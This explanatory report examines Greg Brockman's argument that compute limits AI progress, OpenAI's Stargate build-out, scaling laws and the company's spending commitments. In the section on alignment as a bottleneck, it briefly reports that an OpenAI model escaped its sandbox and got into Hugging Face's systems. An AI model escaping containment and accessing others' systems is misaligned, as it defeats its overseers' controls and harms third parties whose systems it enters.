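# Greg Brockman on compute, Stargate and the timing of AGI

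## Who is Greg Brockman, and how did compute become central to his thinking?

Greg Brockman is an American software engineer who co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2015 and is now its president. In interviews and conference talks he has argued that a shortage of computing power is what holds AI back, that the world needs far more of it, and that artificial general intelligence is near. He also led the effort to build more computing power, including Stargate, a programme of very large data centres that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with the investor SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle. His emphasis has since shifted slightly. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that safety, security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) were becoming almost the bottleneck.

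### Terms

Compute is the computing power that people use to make and run AI models. Depending on the context, people measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or the electricity the chips use. Most of the chips are GPUs, or graphics processing units, which do a huge number of small calculations at once. Chipmakers first designed them to draw video-game images, but modern AI models need the same kind of arithmetic.

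AI models use compute at two stages, training and inference. During training, the model adjusts itself as it works through very large datasets, and later as it practises tasks. Inference happens each time the finished model answers a question or carries out a job. Many GPUs can do either, so a company that is short of them has to choose between building its next model and running its current one.

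Builders describe the largest AI data centres by the power they need, in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly enough to supply 750,000 American homes, according to *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, Goldman's (2025) profile of Brockman for Fortune magazine.

OpenAI says it is trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The company's charter, its published statement of principles, defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition does not require consciousness or humanlike thought, and it does not specify who decides when a system meets it.

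### From payments to deep learning

Brockman grew up in North Dakota and competed in mathematics and chemistry. He learned to program after high school, when a friend told him that nobody would publish the chemistry textbook he was writing and suggested a website. He enrolled at Harvard, transferred to MIT, and in 2010 dropped out to join Stripe, an online payments start-up, as its fourth employee. He became its first chief technology officer.

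During those years, Stripe needed a technical connection to the bank Wells Fargo that normally took nine months, and the team finished it in about a day by treating it like a college problem set. At AI Engineer (2025), a conference for developers, Brockman drew the lesson that some constraints are real, and that the work lies in finding the ones that don't apply to your own circumstances. He seems to have taken the same approach when buying chips from AMD in 2025. Lisa Su, the company's chief executive, told Goldman that partnerships in her industry usually start small and grow in stages, but that Brockman wanted to start with a big one.

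Brockman dates his interest in AI to about 2008, when he read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. He remembered Turing's suggestion that nobody could ever write down all the rules for intelligent conversation, and that the solution was to build a machine that learns as a child does. When he asked a professor for research work in the area, the professor pointed him to parse trees, diagrams of a sentence's grammar, which he could not connect with Turing's idea. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network (a program that learns from examples, without hand-written rules for the task), outperformed conventional image-recognition methods developed over decades. Deep learning, the general method behind AlexNet, then did the same in one field after another.

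After leaving Stripe in 2015, Brockman ordered graphics cards online and built his own GPU machine to try some machine-learning competitions. He told the AI Engineer audience about a complaint in a 1990s paper that neural-network researchers had no new ideas and just wanted bigger computers. He thought bigger computers were exactly what the field needed.

He founded OpenAI that year with Sam Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. According to Goldman, Brockman was effectively the lab's chief executive in the early years, while Altman was still running the start-up incubator Y Combinator.

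### Dota 2 and the $10 billion projection

Brockman traces his conviction about compute to a video game. Dota 2 is a fast strategy game with a large professional scene, and OpenAI set out to train a program that could beat its best players. He told the story in 2025 on Cheeky Pint, the podcast of the Stripe co-founder John Collison. (Goldman quotes the same conversation and names John's brother Patrick as the host; it was John.)

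The two researchers leading the project began by training a small agent on a desktop machine, using 16 processor cores, the parts of a chip that calculate independently, and then moved to 32. Brockman remembers returning to the office each week to find that they had doubled the cores again and that performance had doubled too. He kept wondering when the gains would taper off, and says they never did.

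Brockman says OpenAI arrived at the scaling hypothesis by seeing what worked, and had not set out to prove it, as people assume. The hypothesis is that AI systems keep improving as their builders give them more compute, with larger models and more data to match.

That is a better basis for a belief than theory alone, but his recollection is imprecise. He was speaking about eight years later, and he does not say whether "performance" meant win rate, skill rating or speed of learning. Such a pattern is also easier to find in a game, which offers endless practice and an unambiguous score. The scaling laws, which describe how the prediction errors of language models fall as compute grows, came later and are much stronger evidence.

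Compute made the Dota bot strong, but people chose what it practised and patched it by hand. In Brockman's account, the bot lost a match at the game's international tournament to a professional who used an item it had never met in training. Staff stayed up all night to add the item and retrain the bot. The new version had learned by itself to bait opponents into attacking, but it played the opening badly, so the engineers combined it with the older version, and the result beat the top-ranked player. Brockman would probably agree that both compute and people mattered. He told Collison that progress is fundamentally about compute, but that you also need an algorithm able to absorb it.

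Brockman told Goldman that in 2017 OpenAI began writing down hardware projections far larger than its earlier assumptions, and the team started to think it might need $10 billion of hardware. He said that hardware on that scale requires data centres. OpenAI was then a non-profit with nothing to sell, and the figure was ten times the first investment it would later get from Microsoft. In the Stratechery interview, he also said that from 2017 OpenAI was in touch with nearly every hardware start-up and vendor, telling them how it expected models to develop.

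Goldman writes that Brockman saw infrastructure as central "from the start". At AI Engineer, Brockman gave a slightly different account, calling himself a software person by background and saying that massive infrastructure projects were "not how we set out". The two accounts are consistent if "the start" means 2017, two years after OpenAI was founded.

Brockman later faced the shortage as a manager. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and again when OpenAI added a popular image generator in 2025, demand exceeded what the company could serve. Both times, OpenAI took compute from its researchers to keep the product running. Brockman told the AI Engineer audience that OpenAI tries very hard not to do this, because it amounts to mortgaging the future.

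### Leave, return and the Scaling group

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman and removed Brockman from his board seat. Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, the notes to a podcast interview, recounts that Brockman quit the same day. Both men were back within days.

The following August he went on leave for about three months. Press reports said he and Altman had agreed on the leave because his demanding style was causing tension within teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the decision was Brockman's own and that he had told the whole company he would return.

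There is little evidence from 2024 of Brockman's thinking about compute. Goldman's profile includes two short excerpts from his writing that year. In the post announcing his leave, he called it his first time to relax since co-founding OpenAI nine years earlier. In an internal memo from his return in November, he described a new role focused on "significant technical challenges". Neither argues for more compute, and his fuller statements come from 2025 onwards.

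Brockman's new role took shape within weeks as a group called Scaling, which merged the deep-learning engineers who had worked on research with those who had worked on products. He told Goldman that the group's job was to make sure OpenAI has the computing power it needs to train and run its models, and gets as much as possible out of it. Stargate followed about two months after his return.

By the autumn of 2025 Brockman was the executive leading the whole build-out, and Peter Hoeschele, the head of the Stargate team, reported to him. In October he and Su gave television interviews to announce that OpenAI would deploy about six gigawatts of AMD chips. Su called compute "the currency of intelligence" when describing Brockman's vision to Goldman, though readers may see the phrase attributed to him.

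### Who runs OpenAI's compute now

Several OpenAI infrastructure leaders reported directly to Brockman until the company changed Stargate's leadership, according to iTiger's *OpenAI Appoints New Infrastructure Head Following Strategic Shift in Stargate Initiative*, a summary on an investors' site. In November 2025 OpenAI had hired Sachin Katti, Intel's technology and AI chief. Bloomberg's *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI After Less Than a Year* (2025) quotes Brockman as saying that Katti would work on designing and building the company's compute infrastructure. The Information's *Org Charts* series reported Stargate's new leaders in March 2026, after OpenAI had decided to rent more servers from cloud providers rather than build its own data centres. Katti now oversaw all the Stargate teams.

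Hoeschele and two colleagues left for Meta as the structure changed. Chris Malone, the head of data centres, switched from reporting to Brockman to reporting to Katti before leaving in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

Katti then left too. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI put compute and data centres together under Uday Ruddarraju, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI executive*. Ruddarraju had run infrastructure at Elon Musk's company xAI until July 2025, when he became one of several engineers Brockman recruited from rivals. He became OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute in July 2026. Katti was to leave on 15 November and then take an advisory role, according to Kumar (2026) in *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI “to build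 something new”*. Kumar does not say whom Ruddarraju reports to.

Brockman very likely still has authority over compute, but now as part of running most of the company. In April 2026 he took charge of the product organization while Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, was on medical leave (Axios, *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, 2026). In July, when Simo left for good, he took over the ChatGPT business (PYMNTS, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure*, 2026). By late August, The Verge had reported that Altman remained chief executive while Brockman ran day-to-day operations, according to Parekh's summary in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (2026).

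Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Brockman told reporters in July that he had been "very focused" on compute and model execution the year before, and that his focus was now the "compute-powered economy", his term for an economy in which output depends on access to AI computing power. His attention has moved from getting the machines to what customers do with them, though he still treats compute as the scarce resource.

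### His interest in the argument

Brockman is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and for much of the time he has argued for more compute, he was the executive who bought it. OpenAI has to persuade investors, lenders, chipmakers and governments that the demand for compute is real before they will pay for more of it, and his shares gain value if they believe it. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to TechRadar, and press reports cited by Goldman put its possible valuation at up to $1 trillion.

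The deals can also pay off through share prices. The AMD agreement gave OpenAI an option on up to 10% of AMD, whose shares rose 24% on the day of the announcement. OpenAI therefore raises the value of shares it may come to own when it says publicly that it wants enormous numbers of AMD's chips. Brockman has also put millions of dollars of his own money into Leading the Future, a $100 million fund that supports political candidates who favour lighter regulation and faster deployment of AI.

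None of this makes Brockman wrong about compute. If the 2017 projections are as he describes them, he held the view years before OpenAI had a product or a share price to protect, which counts in favour of his sincerity. But the Dota doublings and the $10 billion figure come from his own account in 2025, when he was raising money and signing chip contracts. Hoeschele offers some support, though he was working for Brockman when he spoke to Goldman. He said that around 2022 he kept asking how much compute the company would need, and that Brockman had always argued for the scale required.

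## Why does he say compute limits AI progress, and is he right?

Brockman thinks adding compute would speed up AI progress more than adding any other input. He said this most flatly in August 2025, in Latent Space's *Greg Brockman on OpenAI's Road to AGI*, a podcast interview about GPT-5 and what would follow it. "The bottleneck is always compute," he said, in a clip that Ivers published in *Two Interviews with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He added that if OpenAI gets a lot of compute, it will find ways to make the most of it.

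Hardly anyone disputes that more compute makes models better. Most of the disagreement is about whether anything else is scarcer than compute, which is a much harder question.

### The scaling laws, worked through

"There's no bend in the scaling laws," Brockman told Goldman in November 2025. A scaling law is a measured relationship between the resources that go into a model and its loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. If data and model size grow to match, loss depends on compute like this:

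L = (C₀ ÷ C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss falls. OpenAI researchers published such laws for language models in 2020, with an α of about 0.05 for compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts the loss by about 21%, and halving it takes roughly a million times the compute.

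The formula gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, and Brockman sees no bend in that line. But each further 11% takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research head, expected pre-training to hit diminishing returns in 2025, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He and Brockman could both be right, since even a perfectly straight scaling law has diminishing returns. Later researchers revised the exponents and added a floor that no amount of compute gets below, but each step still takes far more compute than the last.

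A drop in loss that looks small can also go with a large gain in ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure closer than loss to what people care about, an index from the research group Epoch AI that puts many benchmarks on one scale. Its figures imply that ten times the compute adds about 15 points, close to the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8.

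The index has risen steadily with compute across many orders of magnitude, which supports Brockman. However, outsiders have only uncertain estimates of training compute for models since 2024, so they can't properly check whether the trend holds for the newest and most expensive models.

Brockman accepts that the laws are empirical. In *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), the transcript of an April 2026 talk, he called them a mystery that nobody can fully explain, and said "There's no wall." A few months later, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), an interviewer asked him when the improvement would stop. He replied that whenever a model had failed to scale as expected, the cause was a bug or a mistake in the maths. That may well be true, and engineers who keep finding the bug have good reason to trust the curve. But the claim is hard for outsiders to refute, because OpenAI can attribute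 any departure from the curve to a bug it hasn't found yet.

### Several ways to spend compute

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, is one way to turn compute into ability. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how well it does. A finished model can also use extra compute to think for longer before it answers. Brockman thought in August 2025 that gains from these three multiply, according to TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025), a summary of a broadcast interview. Three improvements of 50% make something about 3.4 times as good if they multiply, compared with 2.5 times if they add.

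He gave a reason in April 2026, in Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. A model with better pre-training is more capable when it starts reinforcement learning, so it makes fewer mistakes and learns faster. This is plausible, but he doesn't say what unit he is multiplying, so it's hard to tell whether the gains multiply or only somewhat increase each other.

He also told Kantrowitz that OpenAI no longer makes its models as big as it can. A bigger model costs more to run, both when serving users and during reinforcement learning, so the company looks for the best combination of intelligence and cost.

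In 2023 many people in the field worried about a "data wall", the point at which AI companies would have used up the good text available for training. When John Collison asked about this on Cheeky Pint, Brockman said that each method follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then flattening, and that people somehow find a new one. Reinforcement learning is an example, because the model's own attempts become its training data. He said the overlapping curves look smooth from far enough away.

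This is probably the weakest step in his argument. The field got past the data wall, but that doesn't guarantee it will find a new method for the next obstacle, and finding one takes new ideas as well as compute.

Brockman accepts that ideas matter. In the April talk he mentioned the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also mentioned much smaller discoveries, such as noticing that the format of the training data was slightly wrong. He told Collison that he values an algorithm for the compute it can absorb. One could also interpret the same history as showing that compute is valuable because it makes ideas practical.

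### Who gets the chips at OpenAI

Brockman's most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. When the company launched GPT-5.5 in 2026, he said in Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have. He said dividing up the compute causes the company's "most intense internal conversations".

OpenAI cut Sora, its video generator, partly for lack of compute. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Sora also belonged to a different branch of technology from the GPT models. OpenAI kept its image generator, which runs on the GPT design, and continued the Sora research only for robotics. In the September 2026 interview with Stratechery, Brockman again named compute as a reason for cutting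 Sora, along with the speed of the field and the need to focus.

OpenAI kept the image generator, which also uses compute but didn't require the company to maintain a second line of research. This suggests that a shortage of chips was only part of the problem. Arguments over allocation show that compute is scarce at OpenAI, but not that another thousand GPUs would speed up research more than another ten excellent researchers would.

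Astra, the model OpenAI announced that September, was its first from a training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Brockman presented this as a feat of engineering, which it surely was, but he declined to discuss the model's size or design, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale. The amount of compute is also unclear, because it depends on which chips OpenAI used and how long they ran.

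One detail about Astra does support his view. Over the year, OpenAI staff had painstakingly written "skills", instructions for the models on how to do things the company's way. Brockman said a number of these now made Astra perform worse, because it could find better approaches by itself.

### Can researchers stand in for chips?

If compute is the binding constraint, hiring more researchers without buying more chips should achieve little. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

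They used these to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily companies swap one input for another when relative prices change. Researchers and compute can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, but neither is much use without the other if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two economic models. Their baseline model counts raw compute. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, companies shifted towards it, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. The alternative model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI models. These experiments get more expensive as AI models grow, even while chips get cheaper. This model's estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

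The gap between these results is enormous. Their formula for research effort, with compute K and labour L given equal weight, is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Suppose K and L both start at 1, and a lab then gets a hundred times the labour with no extra compute. Research effort rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if σ is zero.

Brockman's description of daily life at OpenAI fits the second result better. But Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant in the model they used to test how much those experiments matter. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason, so the question is still open.

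Epoch AI provides some limited evidence. It estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who report this estimate, cite similar proportions for Chinese companies. If this is right, compute limits research mainly by limiting how many ideas people can test, which is close to what Brockman describes. It also means that the value of most research compute depends on how well people choose what to test.

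Labour and compute are also becoming harder to separate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab that uses AI systems in place of human researchers needs more compute for its research, because running those systems takes compute that its experiments also need.

### Where better algorithms come from

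Labs can also make progress through better algorithms, which reach the same ability with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that, each year, algorithms for the whole training process have become between 3.5 and 10 times more efficient and training compute has grown four- to fivefold. If the two gains simply multiply, compute accounts for about 55% of progress on the lower efficiency estimate and 40% on the higher one. On these numbers, compute is a very large source of progress, but not clearly the largest.

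This split assumes that the better algorithms would have helped just as much on smaller computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether algorithmic gains depend on scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, pre-training efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over five years, that compounds to about eightfold for small models and nearly a hundredfold for the largest.

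This is good evidence for Brockman's remark about algorithms absorbing compute, because an improvement that only works in huge models does little for a lab that can't train one. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that combined improvements can yield less than the product of their separate gains. They tested changes within pre-training, whereas Brockman was talking about whole stages, so this doesn't refute him, but it is a reason not to assume that gains multiply until someone has measured them.

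Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what such dependence could mean. In their example, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the lab gets more compute. Another explanation they offer for the data is that labs expected to have ever more compute, so they looked for algorithms that would work well with it. If chips had been scarcer, labs might have found different algorithms.

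The same authors calculate whether AI that improves AI could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. In their model, it could if each extra point on Epoch's index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity boost from using Claude, which works out to about 9% a point over the 16 points gained since early 2025. The true figure is probably lower, because the fourfold estimate is probably too high. So for now, fast progress seems to need more compute or human labour, and compute is an important input. The calculation is very rough, though, and the boost per point has been rising.

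### Sutskever's case for ideas

Brockman's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks the field is short of ideas rather than compute. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he described the years from 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said companies all pursued scaling because it carried little risk, and the field now has more companies than ideas. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models still generalise far worse than people do. He also pointed out that some of the most important ideas needed very little compute to prove. AlexNet, for example, ran on two GPUs.

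Brockman sees nearly the opposite. "The problem in this field is too much opportunity," he told Kantrowitz in April 2026, because, he said, almost any mathematically sound idea starts to give decent results. He also said text models would lead to AGI and that the debate over how far they can go was over.

Brockman and Sutskever may be talking about different kinds of ideas. Brockman seems to mean improvements and applications that work with deep learning as it is, and OpenAI has more of these than it can run. Sutskever wants a new way for models to learn, and a lab could easily lack both that and enough chips. Each man's view also suits his company, since Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has far less compute than OpenAI.

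Compute may eventually supply some of the ideas too. Cunningham and colleagues report that in an April 2026 test of AI research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Choosing a good next step falls short of inventing a new method of learning, but it's the sort of judgement that Sutskever treats as scarce.

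### From energy to alignment

Brockman has named other bottlenecks too, including energy. In 2025 he told Collison that OpenAI could well end up short of it, and that this was how it should be, with energy turned into intelligence and no other constraint. An energy shortage is really a limit on compute, because chips need power to run. Collison objected that permits and power plants don't grow exponentially, and Brockman answered that markets respond when demand is strong enough. But money can't always overcome local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

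Brockman gave the talk "Why Human Attention Is the New Bottleneck" on 20 April 2026, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). In it, he complained that people spend much of their effort explaining to their computers what is going on. He also said no when the interviewer asked whether OpenAI had enough compute. Attention limits how much people get out of AI agents, but not necessarily how capable the agents are.

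His September 2026 remark about safety, security and alignment went further, because it was about a bottleneck to development itself. He told Stratechery that OpenAI wants to advance all three alongside capability. They take up resources that could go elsewhere. Much of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, and OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. The interviewer pressed him on an earlier incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Brockman replied that there had been a sandbox and that the AI had found very creative ways out of it.

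Compute can partly ease this bottleneck, as the share of Astra's compute that went into alignment suggests. OpenAI also had Astra look for weaknesses in the company's systems and help fix them. But Brockman said that building a more secure sandbox had taken some of OpenAI's best engineers, and the company couldn't have done that just by adding GPUs. If work like this delays a model, compute isn't always the bottleneck.

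## How much compute does he say the world needs, and what has Stargate delivered?

Brockman gave his largest figure on 22 September 2025, when he, Altman and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went on CNBC to announce a partnership. He said the world would need 10 billion GPUs and that ideally every person would have a dedicated one, according to TechRadar's *You really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU*. AI would then keep working for people while they slept. The figure amounts to a little over one GPU for everyone alive, so it is closer to a headcount than to a forecast of what people will buy.

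### What 10 billion GPUs would take

At one kilowatt each, 10 billion GPUs would draw 10 terawatts. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, so the chips would need nearly three times the entire supply.

One kilowatt per GPU is too low for current hardware. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page that tracks Stargate's first site in Texas, lists about 50,000 GPUs and 103 megawatts for one building. That is about 2 kilowatts per GPU before cooling, so 10 billion GPUs would need about 20 terawatts. TechRadar's figure of "petawatt-scale" electricity is about 50 times too high, because a petawatt is 1,000 terawatts, or 100 kilowatts per GPU.

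The cost is just as unrealistic. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Abilene site at $31.2 billion, or about $78,000 for each of its roughly 400,000 GPUs. Ten billion GPUs at that price would cost $780 trillion, six or seven times the world's annual economic output. The price of a given amount of computing will fall, but not soon enough to make ten billion GPUs affordable.

Brockman more or less agrees. In April 2026 he told Key Context that one GPU per person was "a good baseline" and an evocative thing to think about, but that billions of GPUs were "not in anyone's cards". He thought 10 million or 50 million was realistic, or perhaps slightly more. Those two figures are 0.1% and 0.5% of the number he gave on CNBC.

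He didn't give a date or make clear whether he meant OpenAI or the whole industry. If he meant the industry, the lower figure is close to what already exists. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's older H100s, and each GPU at Abilene is equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

### Buying compute and reselling it

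He made the business case in *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, the April 2026 talk: "We buy, rent, build compute, and we resell it at a margin." He argued that OpenAI should keep growing as long as the margin is positive, because demand for intelligence is unlimited. When ChatGPT launched, he recalled, his team asked how much compute to buy. He told them "All of it", and they thought he was joking.

In November 2025 he told Goldman that ten times the compute might not bring ten times the revenue, but would come close. By June 2026 he was stressing how few people used AI agents, which carry out whole tasks and need far more compute than a chat. He put the number at 10 to 20 million, compared with about a billion ChatGPT users, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. If even a tenth of ChatGPT's users took up agents, agents would have five to ten times as many users.

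Demand has plenty of room to grow, but a positive margin today isn't enough to justify buying compute without limit. OpenAI has to commit to data centres years before it knows what it can charge for their output. The margin on the next gigawatt could also be much lower than the average, and Brockman doesn't say whether his margin includes the cost of training new models.

OpenAI's revenue in late 2026 provides a small test of Brockman's view. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity running at Abilene grew by a third over nearly the same period. OpenAI has other compute and may have used the new buildings for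 research, so this doesn't refute Brockman. But the Wall Street Journal report that Forlini cites partly blames the poor reception of the new model, which more GPUs wouldn't have fixed, so demand for OpenAI's models may be limited even if demand for intelligence isn't.

### The announced sums

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. They said they would invest up to $500 billion over four years, and OpenAI set a goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. Work on the first Stargate data centre, in Abilene, had already started in spring 2024.

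More deals followed that autumn, including deals for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and about six gigawatts of AMD chips. By November 2025, Goldman put OpenAI's commitments at $1.4 trillion, more than a hundred times its reported annual revenue of about $13 billion.

Later figures are hard to compare with these. Two come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI told investors in February its compute bill would be around $600bn*, and the latest comes from 박 (2026), *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

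| Date | Sum | Period | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Up to $500 billion | Four years | Stargate data centres and other US infrastructure, with partners' money | Goldman |
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | About eight years, according to Altman | OpenAI's commitments for about 30 gigawatts | Goldman |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | Compute | Stan |
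| July 2026 | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Computing power and infrastructure | Stan |
| December 2026 | About $750 billion | To the end of the decade | Compute commitments | 박 |

OpenAI presented the February figure as more moderate. Spread evenly, the original $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, and February's $600 billion over five years is $120 billion a year. The July figure is $171 billion a year, almost the original pace. As Stan points out, some of the rise since February may come from a broader definition.

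The July presentation also showed OpenAI's revenue rising from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, which would require growth of roughly 77% a year. OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion in cash over the period, less than the $305 billion it had projected in May, even though its planned spending had gone up. Stan attributes the lower figure to partners financing much of the building.

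### What became of Nvidia's $100 billion

The partnership announced on CNBC was a letter of intent. According to OpenAI (2025), Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of a planned 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies planned to have the first gigawatt running in the second half of 2026, on a new generation of chips called Vera Rubin. They hoped to settle the details within weeks.

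Nvidia never invested the full $100 billion. Huang said in February 2026 that the figure was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest one step at a time, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). Nvidia then put in $30 billion as part of a $110 billion round that also included Amazon and SoftBank, according to Gizmodo. In March, Huang said the rest was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026).

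The chip orders remained in place. In August, Huang said OpenAI had committed to substantial deployments through 2030, which amount to about 12 gigawatts, according to *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026).

Nvidia now supports OpenAI mostly through guarantees. It had planned to guarantee $250 billion of OpenAI's obligations but cut this to under $120 billion in August, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. Days later, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is building at a former uranium plant in Ohio. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of that loss, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

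The headline figure of 10 gigawatts for this campus refers to new energy infrastructure. The lease covers up to about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). The first 0.8 gigawatts should come online in 2028, and OpenAI expects construction to run through 2032.

### Secured, under construction, running

In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed its 10-gigawatt goal almost three years early, having added more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days. But the goal in OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is for "securing" capacity, which includes capacity that is contracted but not yet built. Abilene, the only US Stargate site operating at the time, was running at about 0.3 gigawatts.

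Even specialists had trouble establishing that number. Epoch AI's April survey of the seven US sites put Abilene at 0.6 gigawatts, based on four buildings that looked finished in satellite images. Oracle then posted that 200 megawatts were operational. Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains that this implied about 300 megawatts for the whole facility, including cooling and other equipment, so Epoch AI went back to counting two buildings.

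The survey found construction work at all seven sites, which are planned to total just over 9 gigawatts. The other six are in Texas (two), New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. None of them was running in April, and most were due to finish in late 2028. The second Texas site, planned for 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, still had nothing online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

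Abilene has grown quickly since. Epoch AI puts the power for its computing equipment alone at 103 megawatts in September 2025, 206 in December, 412 in May 2026 and 618 in September, when Oracle confirmed that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Extrapolating from how long an earlier building took, Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around 1 November, which would bring the total to 824 megawatts, or about 1.2 gigawatts with cooling. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at the site, and people already use that model.

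That makes Abilene the third-largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, behind Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2, at 946. Estimates like these are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

OpenAI also rents a growing amount of compute from cloud companies outside Stargate. In November 2026, the cloud provider TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity over six years (Dina (2026), in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). Abilene's output is therefore a fair measure of Stargate but not of all OpenAI's compute.

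### Was Stargate the fastest way to build?

OpenAI's partners chose to build their own gas plants at several sites because a grid connection can take years. This went well at first. Crusoe, which is building Abilene, finished the first two buildings in about 12 months, the fastest time the research firm Cleanview has measured.

The later buildings were slower, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe had planned to finish the third and fourth in March 2026, but Cleanview wrote that they still weren't online in June, slightly later than Epoch AI's estimate. Problems with power and cooling had taken the site offline for days at a time in its first winter. Meanwhile, Amazon built the New Carlisle site for Anthropic using grid power, and it passed a gigawatt in March.

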